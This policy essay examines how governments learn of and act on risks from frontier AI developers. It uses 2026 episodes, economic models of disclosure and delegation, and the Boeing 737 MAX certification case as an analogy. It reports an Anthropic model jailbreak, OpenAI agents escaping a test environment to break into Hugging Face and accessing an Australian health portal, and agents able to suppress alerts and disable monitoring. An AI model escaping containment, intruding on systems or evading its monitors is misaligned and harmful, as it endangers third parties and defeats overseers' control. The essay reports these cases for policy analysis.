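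Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, without defined criteria or any guarantee of a hearing or appeal.

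In June the government had evidence and was willing to act on it, but it had no law written for the purpose and perhaps lacked the skill to judge what the jailbreak meant. Lutnick could stop a model in an evening, but he had no process for deciding whether to do so. This gap shows why Egan and colleagues treat incident response and policy agility as separate capacities.

### Hugging Face and the Australian portal

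In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI had the records for a week without recognising what they showed, so a law requiring it to report what it knew would not have helped that week.

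Washington's response was slow and hard to see. On 28 September, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked why the government had announced no federal investigation of the companies, according to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. Two days later, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry earlier in September.

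California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and, before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. He calls the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested these claims.

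The lawsuit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which long predate AI regulation. SB 53, the state's AI safety act, might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, but a nuisance claim can address a danger that the legislature did not foresee. The lawsuit also gives Bonta access to better evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand the other's relevant documents, whereas under SB 53 the state receives only summaries.

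Bonta needs those documents because much of his public case comes from OpenAI. The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a paper OpenAI published a month later, which found that models get harder to supervise as they get more capable. Bonta argues that the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

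OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint has some force, because if the developer that publishes most about its failures is the easiest to sue, others will learn to publish less. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety, and if the state ignored false assurances, developers would have more reason to give them.

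California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. A court could instead count each person misled as a violation, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. For a company of OpenAI's size, that demand and a court order to change its testing matter far more than $200,000.

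In a separate case, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out. New York's rule for serious incidents would have required a report within 72 hours, had it been in force and covered the case.

An online portal normally keeps records of who uses it, so the Australian government may not have depended entirely on OpenAI for evidence. Officials could in principle have found unusual activity in those records, though they probably couldn't have told that an AI agent was behind it. But they would have had no comparable records of their own to show whether research in San Francisco was getting faster.

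### What government testers can see

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both test AI models for their governments. They can test a model that is on sale without the developer's help, measuring its abilities, looking for jailbreaks and comparing it with older models, as long as they follow the developer's terms of use. Much of the factual dispute in June was about this kind of comparison.

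For most other evidence, including unreleased models, versions with the safeguards switched off, and internal records, governments need the company's consent or a legal power to demand access. Anthropic's promises after the June dispute show how much this arrangement depends on goodwill. The company offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the tests. This help would improve the tests, but testers who rely on it could lose it if they antagonise the company.

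The offer applies, before broad release, to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". A model that was much better at AI research but no better at hacking might not qualify, unless officials treated research automation as a national security matter. A model that Anthropic never meant to release might not qualify either.

Even for a model headed for release, government access may come late. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access before release. In the earlier example, a lab uses each model internally for six months and gains 30 points a year. Government testers would first see a model after five months of internal use, when the lab's best model would already be 12.5 points ahead of it.

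Government testers who have the model still lack much of what METR used. By testing the model, they can find out whether it writes good experiment code, but not how much of the company's research it does or whether the company is short of computing power. To learn those things, they would need to read internal records and interview staff.

Governments also restrict what their testers can tell others. Days after the June executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the company's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", but outsiders had only Anthropic's word for this. In October, Warren and Blumenthal were still asking the administration which risks its tests covered, what benchmarks it used and what happened when a model failed.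 Parts of the federal government may therefore know much that Congress and the states do not.

### How a mandatory review became voluntary

Ten days before Lutnick improvised his order, the administration settled on a voluntary system. The two senators, citing press reports, say that the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a much stronger system in May. Under that draft, frontier models would have undergone a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked any model it judged too risky.

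Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly objected, and the plan became voluntary and narrower. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly took their concerns to Trump, and a 90-day testing window shrank to 30 days. The senators giving this account are political opponents relying on press reports, and they have asked for the drafts and correspondence that could confirm it. If it is accurate, the government had designed a proper power to stop a model but gave it up after the companies complained, which left it without one in June.

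The episode also complicates Anthropic's position, because the company wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. It may have objected to how the draft would have worked, or to the lack of a statute behind it. But outsiders cannot easily distinguish either objection from supporting regulation in general while opposing this particular draft.

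On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves open the possibility of regulation later. Trump called it morally binding, but it gives the government no legal means of enforcement. On 4 October he launched a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

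Trump had by then rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He sees AI as critical to competition with other countries and as a driver of the stock market, according to WPXI. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei in October, calling his warnings alarmist and arguing that managing AI's risks did not mean pausing development or giving up America's lead. Their reasons don't depend on how fast Anthropic's research is moving, so better measurements alone might not have changed their minds.

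The chief executives raised the matter again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous development, and hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### From hacking to acceleration

Almost all of the year's interventions concerned hacking. A breach happens at a particular time, and often a victim or another outsider can report it. Amazon found the Fable jailbreak, and Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Research inside a developer, however, could double in speed without anyone outside noticing. The security cases therefore probably make governments look better informed about AI than they would be about an acceleration.

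Export law can do little to stop the internal work that drives an acceleration, because an American who uses a model inside the United States exports nothing. Lutnick's June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, but left American staff free to keep using them for research. The Center for AI Safety therefore exaggerates how much existing law can do when it suggests that a government willing to block models with hacking abilities could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. Congress could pass such a ban, but the June order is a poor model for it.

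The order restricted access by nationality, an unlikely choice for a government trying to control the pace of AI research, but it might still have slowed Anthropic's research by accident. Rozenshtein warned that restricting access to the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

California's lawsuit might do more. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents properly, that could slow some internal research, since the company would have to build the monitoring before running the agents. But Bonta is asking the court to make testing safe, and a company could comply and then double the pace of its research.

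After METR published its findings on 5 November, the clearest sign of interest in Washington was Representative Trahan's effort to add audits of recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, though that effort may have had other causes. The executive branch said nothing publicly, but officials may have questioned Anthropic in private. ETV Bharat notes that the administration had been encouraging the companies to police themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to demand more in public.

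Anthropic did warn one federal agency in writing, because its share offering required a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *AI #193*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an amended version in which Anthropic wrote that "we may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That wording is more cautious than Rodriguez's account, in which Anthropic declares in its latest filing that it has met that definition. The commission's job, though, is to see that investors get accurate information, and it has no mandate to decide whether the research is moving too fast to be safe.

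Congress can demand METR's unredacted report without a new law. If the next Congress doesn't ask for it, it could not easily cite the redactions as a reason for failing to act.

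## When one party knows and another decides, who should hold the power?

If Congress obtained METR's full report, the evidence would reach people who already have the authority to act. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) describes this kind of transfer as one of two ways to unite knowledge with the right to decide. The other is to give the decision to the people who have the knowledge.

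Who should hold the power depends partly on how hard the knowledge is to pass on. Prices and quantities are easy to communicate, but experience and knowledge of particular circumstances are harder because the recipient has to understand them well enough to act. This is why students who own a physics textbook still pay for lessons. Learning also takes time, and an opportunity can disappear before the recipient has learned enough to use it. Because nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter, someone has to pass on a much larger body of material, most of which will never be used. The fact that mattered may be obvious afterwards, and it would have been easy to send on its own.

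A developer can report the computing power behind a model in one line, but will find it much harder to convey why its researchers think AI agents now choose good experiments. Even METR, with help from Anthropic's staff, remained unsure of some answers. Short summaries lose much of this detail, just as a merchant can't learn which ship has room from a figure for all the empty cargo space at sea.

Moving the decision avoids these costs but creates what Jensen and Meckling call the control problem, since whoever receives the right to decide may use it for private ends. Markets handle this by letting people buy and sell rights, so an owner who uses an asset badly loses some of its value. That incentive is weak for whoever sets the pace of AI research, because most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on others.

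### The right to decide and real control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims are similar enough, she does better to approve his proposal than to risk choosing something worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

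In their model, the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Her preferred project is worth B to her, and his preferred project is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and e is 0.9. An official who learns the facts in 10% of cases has an expected benefit of 58.6, and the developer gets its way in 81% of cases. If she learns them in half of cases, her expected benefit rises to 77, and the developer gets its way in 45%.

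The developer may respond by investigating less, because its findings matter less when she can overrule it. If e falls to 0.5, her expected benefit drops to 65, removing about two-thirds of the gain from closer scrutiny. For Aghion and Tirole, avoiding this loss of initiative is a main reason to delegate formal authority. It is probably a weaker reason in AI, since developers would study their own productivity anyway to compete. They have less commercial reason to study the dangers that faster research creates for others, and delegation might not give them more. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who controls the decision learns what is best for himself, while one who can only advise may have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both sides.

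A superior loses real authority when she has too much to supervise or too little time to investigate. A rapid acceleration would cause both problems for a small agency. So giving the agency a new legal power to halt a model might still leave the developer in effective control unless the agency also had staff who could judge the evidence. But a poorly informed official doesn't always defer to the developer. Lutnick suspended Anthropic's models in June on evidence he may have misread.

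### Why silence should give a company away

If a company can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, an authority should in theory learn everything without forcing disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of work to separate 1981 papers by the economists Grossman and Milgrom.

In a simple model, the danger of each developer's research is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each developer wants officials to think its own number is low. If all of them stay silent, officials assume the average, 50. Every developer below 50 then gains by publishing its evidence. Officials infer that those still silent average 75, so developers between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the most dangerous research has nothing to gain by publishing, and officials assume that any silent developer's number is 100.

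This argument requires officials to know that the evidence exists. Suppose instead that a developer has evidence with probability q and otherwise has none, and that it cannot prove it has none. On a scale from 0 to 1, it now publishes only if the danger is below

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

If q is 0.75, t is two-thirds. A developer with evidence of a danger above 67 out of 100 stays silent, and officials can't distinguish it from a developer with no evidence. Half of the silent developers are hiding evidence and half have none, so officials estimate the average danger among them at 67. A developer whose true figure is 99 benefits greatly from being judged by that average.

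If q rises to 0.96, only developers above 83 hide their evidence. A law could raise q by requiring every developer to run a standard test and confirm that it had done so, even if the results stayed private. Officials could then ask why a company had not published its result.

Innocent reasons for secrecy also weaken the inference. Suppose publishing would expose trade secrets, harming a developer as much as a 30-point rise in perceived danger. Developers above 40 then stay silent, and officials can infer only that the silent developers average 70. Anthropic had commercial reasons for redacting METR's report, so readers could not assume the worst there either. The argument also assumes that the audience reacts to silence. If officials treat a missing figure as no news, a developer with a bad figure loses nothing by withholding it.

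### What an unverifiable report can convey

A company can't always prove what it knows. Its opinion of how much AI contributes to its progress rests partly on judgement, and officials may have no way to check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert whose claims can't be checked reports, in effect, only a range that contains the truth.

Let θ be the amount of freedom a developer's research ought to have, from 0 (a complete halt) to 1 (no limits), with every value equally likely. The authority chooses a level a and loses (a − θ)². The developer knows θ but wants θ + b, where b is its bias. Both sides know b.

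The authority can't rely on exact reports from the developer. If it believed them, the developer would add b to the truth, and if it subtracted b to correct for this, the developer would add more.

A vaguer report can work if b is small. Suppose b = 0.1 and the developer may say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.5. The authority would answer with the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75. A developer whose true state is 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "high". The dividing line has to move down to 0.3, where the authority's answers are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer on that line wants 0.4, so it is indifferent between the two reports. "Low" then narrows the truth to a range of 0.3 and "high" to a range of 0.7, so a claim that goes against the developer's interest is more informative than one that serves it.

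Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general formulas. A report can distinguish N levels only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two levels require a bias below 1/4, and three require a bias below 1/12. The authority's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Even with no bias (b = 0), a report with N levels leaves some loss because each level covers a range. Bias adds to the loss by making the ranges unequal. With b = 0.1 and two levels, the loss is 0.031. With b = 0.3, no report conveys any information, since the developer would nearly always ask for more freedom and the authority would ignore the request.

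### Delegating, setting limits or checking

An authority that decides without knowing θ should choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the developer always chooses θ + b, and the loss is b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2000) explains that a principal might accept that loss because the decision then uses everything the expert knows.

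At b = 0.1, the loss from delegation is 0.010, about a third of the loss from relying on a report. At b = 0.3, it is 0.090, slightly more than the loss from deciding with no information. Delegation is better whenever b is below about 0.289 (the square root of 1/12), which includes every case in which a report conveys any information.

The authority can also delegate up to a limit. Jain and Roy point out that capping the expert's discretion works well when the conflict is small, a result that goes back to Holmström in 1977. In this example the best cap is 1 − b, and the average loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any bias b up to 0.5.

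| Developer's bias b | Deciding blind | Best report | Full delegation | Delegation up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A cap helps most when the developer's knowledge is valuable but the developer is too biased to be given full control. The authority can enforce a cap without knowing everything the developer knows, but it must be able to tell whether the developer has exceeded it. That is a serious obstacle when regulators may not know which models a company uses internally. A government with no power over internal research has in effect given the developer full control, however biased the developer is.

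Suppose an auditor can discover θ exactly and tell the authority, which then chooses correctly and loses nothing. The audit is worth whatever the authority would have lost without it. If the authority's alternatives are deciding blind, relying on a report or delegating fully, the audit is worth 0.010 at b = 0.1 and 0.083 at b = 0.3, about eight times as much. If the authority can also set a cap, the audit is worth 0.009 and 0.054, a sixfold difference. An audit that costs the equivalent of 0.02 would therefore be worth buying if the developer is the more biased one, but not if it is the less biased one.

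Even a rough audit can provide most of this benefit. If the auditor can tell only which quarter of the scale contains the truth, the authority can reduce its loss to 0.005 by choosing the middle of that quarter. This eliminates about 90% of the loss that remains under the best cap at b = 0.3, but only about 40% at b = 0.1. An estimate as wide as METR's for Anthropic can therefore be useful to a government that has good reason to distrust the developer.

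A mediator who can't check the facts adds much less. Jain and Roy cite a result for a neutral mediator who hears the developer's unverified report and recommends a decision. Under the best possible rule, the loss is b(1 − b)/3, or 0.030 at b = 0.1 and 0.070 at b = 0.3. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that adding the right amount of random error to the messages can achieve the same loss. The authority reacts less strongly to a message that may be an error, so the developer has less to lose by admitting bad news. When the bias is large, neither method is nearly as valuable as an audit.

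### Where the model fits poorly

The authority in this model knows exactly how biased the developer is, but real officials don't, and this uncertainty increases the average loss from delegation. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average loss from full delegation is 0.080, twice the loss with a known bias of 0.2. Large biases raise the average disproportionately because the loss grows with the square of the error.

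Uncertainty can also help a trustworthy developer. Blume and colleagues describe work by Morgan and Stocken in which an expert who shares the decision-maker's preferences can fully reveal the state when it is low enough. Here, that means a developer admitting that its research needs tight limits. A warning may therefore be more credible than a reassurance. But that depends on the warning hurting the company, and a claim of dangerous speed may also attract investors.

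Bias can change with business conditions. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, when the public forecast is precise, the manager's reports can distinguish five levels of local conditions after weak-demand news but none after strong-demand news. The best forecast is deliberately vaguer and allows four levels or two. They find that such vagueness reduces the decision-maker's loss by up to about 10%. A developer's reports might likewise become less reliable during an investment boom, just when it has the money to speed up. Controlling what the developer hears about the market would be a poor substitute for an audit.

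**Irreversible decisions.** Squaring the error treats too much freedom and too little as equally bad, but an irreversible mistake may be far worse than a delay. Suppose the loss from too much freedom is nine times the loss from an equal error toward too little. An authority deciding blind should then choose 0.25 instead of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.19. Full delegation at b = 0.2, which was better than deciding blind when the losses were equal, would now produce a loss of 0.36. It is better only when the bias is below 0.144, half the earlier threshold of 0.289. An official who thinks the irreversible mistake would be losing America's lead to China could use the same reasoning to justify more delegation.

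The model also allows only one decision. If an authority can impose a short pause and lift it later, it can act on rougher evidence than it would need for a permanent rule.

In practice, evidence of AI acceleration is spread across rival developers, their employees and outside assessors. This can help the authority, because one company's data may contradict another's claims. But combining this knowledge is hard. Jensen and Meckling note the same difficulty in firms whose designers, manufacturers and marketers must work together on a new product. If the authority instead lets each company set its own pace, the companies remain in the race described earlier.

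**A biased authority.** So far we have assumed that the authority wants what is best for the public. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2019) studies superiors who value power for its own sake and may refuse to delegate decisions, especially at the top of a hierarchy. Suppose an official always wants 0.2 less freedom than the public interest requires, and the developer wants 0.1 more. With a perfect audit, the official gets exactly what he wants and the public's loss is 0.040, compared with 0.010 if the developer had decided.

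Regulatory capture causes a different failure. If the official comes to share a developer's bias of 0.3, the developer no longer has a reason to mislead him and can report the exact truth. The official then chooses what the developer would have chosen, and the public bears the same loss of 0.090 as under full delegation. A legislature that judged the official by how much the company told him would see nothing wrong.

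## What happened when the FAA let Boeing check its own aircraft?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner design before the aircraft carries passengers. For more than 50 years it has delegated part of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX through this process in March 2017. Two nearly new MAXs then crashed in similar circumstances, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

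The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its conclusions deserve more caution than the emails and test results it quotes.

### Company employees, government decisions

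The delegation programme is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The manufacturer plans the tests and analyses that will show whether a design meets the rules, and the FAA decides which items its own engineers will check and which to delegate. On a delegated item, a company employee called an authorised representative examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the item complies. The FAA is then supposed to review this work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it approves the design. The company pays and supervises the representative throughout.

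The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Aircraft have become more complex, the manufacturer's engineers know them best, and the agency has limited staff. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Without delegation, the FAA would have had to do almost 17 times as many itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 45 staff. Of these, 24 were engineers, just six of them senior. The staff oversaw about 1,500 authorised representatives, or more than 60 per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work to do.

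ODA also loosened the representatives' connection to the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, which the FAA had fully implemented by 2009, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. This arrangement was partly meant to reduce inquiries to the experts, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that it kept representatives from raising concerns freely. An engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the older one, designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

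The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical features for itself, so it had to recognise which features were which. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, so the number it kept had fallen from 59 to 12. The delegated work included safety documents for new flight-control software.

### How the software gained power over the tail

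The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The first version was for certain high-speed manoeuvres.

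In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. Their minutes warned that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative also agreed.

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so this discount alone could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

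In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a more powerful MCAS to meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. The software could now act at low speed, and each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

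The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times.

Boeing therefore depended on pilots to counter a malfunction, although most of them did not know MCAS existed. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what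 would happen if parts of the system failed.

In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 another raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, but colleagues dismissed them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to respond, although others at Boeing had this information.

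### Which parts of the FAA knew

Information about the redesign also failed to spread within the FAA.

| FAA office | Its work on the MAX | What it knew about the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's delegated work | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
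| Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | Knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the other offices |

The group that let Boeing delete MCAS from the manual therefore did not know how powerful the software had become. The FAA's own test pilots did know about the redesign, so Boeing had not hidden it from the whole agency. Boeing still had a duty to update its certification plans and notify the oversight office, and it did neither.

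AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international reviewers concluded the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's proposal for certifying it. The reviewers also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019).

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Auditing Boeing's compliance with that process would not have been enough to reveal the danger. The yearly audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could have the same weakness.

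### Pressure on the people who checked

In November 2016, as Boeing was completing the MAX's certification, it surveyed the authorised representatives about undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived it, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress. Teal and the MAX programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew about the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

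The survey doesn't show how many findings of compliance were wrong, and a representative who felt pressure may have resisted it. But if nearly a third of the people acting for the FAA feared reporting pressure, the agency could infer little about their independence from a lack of complaints.

The FAA already had a warning by 2015, when it settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations with Boeing. These had found, among other things, that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profits Boeing made from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred.

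Pressure also affected the FAA's own staff. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787 Dreamliner, and it called the agency captured. Two disputes alone would be weak evidence of capture, since managers can have good technical reasons for overruling engineers. An FAA staff survey from the winter of 2019–20 adds some support, as 56% of respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so.

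### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018, a lack of information was no longer the FAA's main problem. The agency issued an emergency directive to pilots on 7 November, but deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after they asked about it. In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not re-examined possible failures after the 2016 redesign. The FAA also learned that a cockpit alert meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAXs, which Boeing had known for 14 months.

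That December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. US airlines, by comparison, had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The estimate may have seemed to allow time for this. If the fleet lasted 30 years, fifteen crashes would average one every two years, and the chance of a crash in any three months would be about 12%. In early 2019 the chance would have looked lower, because Boeing had yet to build most of the fleet. An official who trusted the figures could have thought it reasonable to wait a few months, especially since pilots had received a warning.

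But there was already reason to doubt the estimate. The MAX had crashed once in only 19 months of service, a higher rate than one every two years, even though the fleet was a fraction of its eventual size. One crash could have been bad luck, but it made waiting riskier than the estimate alone suggested. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, about three months after the FAA's calculation.

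The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, and its own experts had identified the defect and predicted more deaths. The agency said in its defence that it had lacked the data to justify grounding. Its failure to act looks largely like a choice, but part of the agency may have been uninformed. In December 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. An agency can therefore have evidence that does not reach the official who should act on it.

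China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. They probably knew less than the FAA about how Boeing had designed MCAS, but they needed less evidence before acting. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can operate safety-critical controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each person a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with that person's work. The act also gives manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

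Under the law, Boeing continued to pay the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay or furlough decisions.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, even while the FAA was examining Boeing's repairs to MCAS, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Republicans controlled that committee, so criticism of the FAA and Boeing came from both parties. In 2021 the inspector general told the FAA to develop a risk-based approach to overseeing ODA, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

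By then the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for two models, the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing kept its delegated role in checking new designs.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and failed to reinstall the four bolts that held it in place. Federal accident investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

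The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX before that aircraft left the factory, but its inspectors still did not know enough about what happened earlier on the production line. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

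After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. It also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, and that September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s again. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which kept FAA inspectors involved and let them compare Boeing's work with their own.

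### The safety record as a defence

The FAA delegated more of its checks to manufacturers over decades in which flying became much safer. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the agency pointed out that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. If letting companies check their own aircraft were as reckless as the MAX case suggests, many more airliners should have crashed.

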